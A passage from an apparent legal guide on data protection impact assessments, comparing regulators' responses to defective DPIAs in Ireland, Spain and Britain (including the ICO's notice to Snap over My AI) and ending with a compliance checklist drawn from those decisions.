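Regulators respond differently to a defective DPIA. In Ireland, the Data Protection Commission based its order to stop facial matching on the lack of a valid legal basis. It gave the department nine months to find one, and a better DPIA alone would not satisfy the order. In Spain, the defective DPIA was enough for the regulator to suspend Aena's system. The ICO was prepared to do the same in Britain. Its preliminary notice would have barred Snap from processing British users' data for My AI until the ICO confirmed in writing that a revised DPIA complied.

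The distinction therefore matters more to individuals than to controllers. Suppose the city has a valid legal basis for its fraud score but never carried out a DPIA. A recipient probably could not have the score erased for that reason alone. But the authority could still ban the next round of scoring, and the city would then lose the use of the system, just as it would without a legal basis.

The recipient has a stronger case if the city also cannot explain why it needs the score, because its public task is a legal basis only for necessary processing. An empty section on necessity leaves the city with little evidence to defend its legal basis, though it does not prove that the score is unnecessary. The empty section can therefore support findings of both a minor breach and a major one.

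### A checklist from the decisions

Each check below comes from a finding against a controller or from something a controller conceded. Points marked "provisional" come from the ICO's preliminary notice to Snap, which Snap addressed in the fifth version of its assessment.

| Check | Case |
|---|---|
| The controller completed a DPIA of the whole system before launch | Test and Trace (conceded) |
| A DPIA covers each major upgrade of an older high-risk system | Irish facial matching |
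| The DPIA deals with who may select people and places, and within what limits | Bridges |
| It explains how the data reach advertisers and how long the controller keeps them | Snap (provisional) |
| It gives reasons why the processing is necessary and proportionate | Irish facial matching, Aena |
| It explains why less intrusive methods would not be enough | Aena |
| It analyses whether the cited law really permits the processing | Irish facial matching |
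| It assesses how intrusive continuous tracking is | GPS tagging |
| It assesses harm to children or other vulnerable people and includes measures for them | GPS tagging, Snap (provisional) |
| It gives a reason for each risk rating | Snap (provisional) |
| It explains how each safeguard works, and the safeguard is still in the product | Snap (provisional) |
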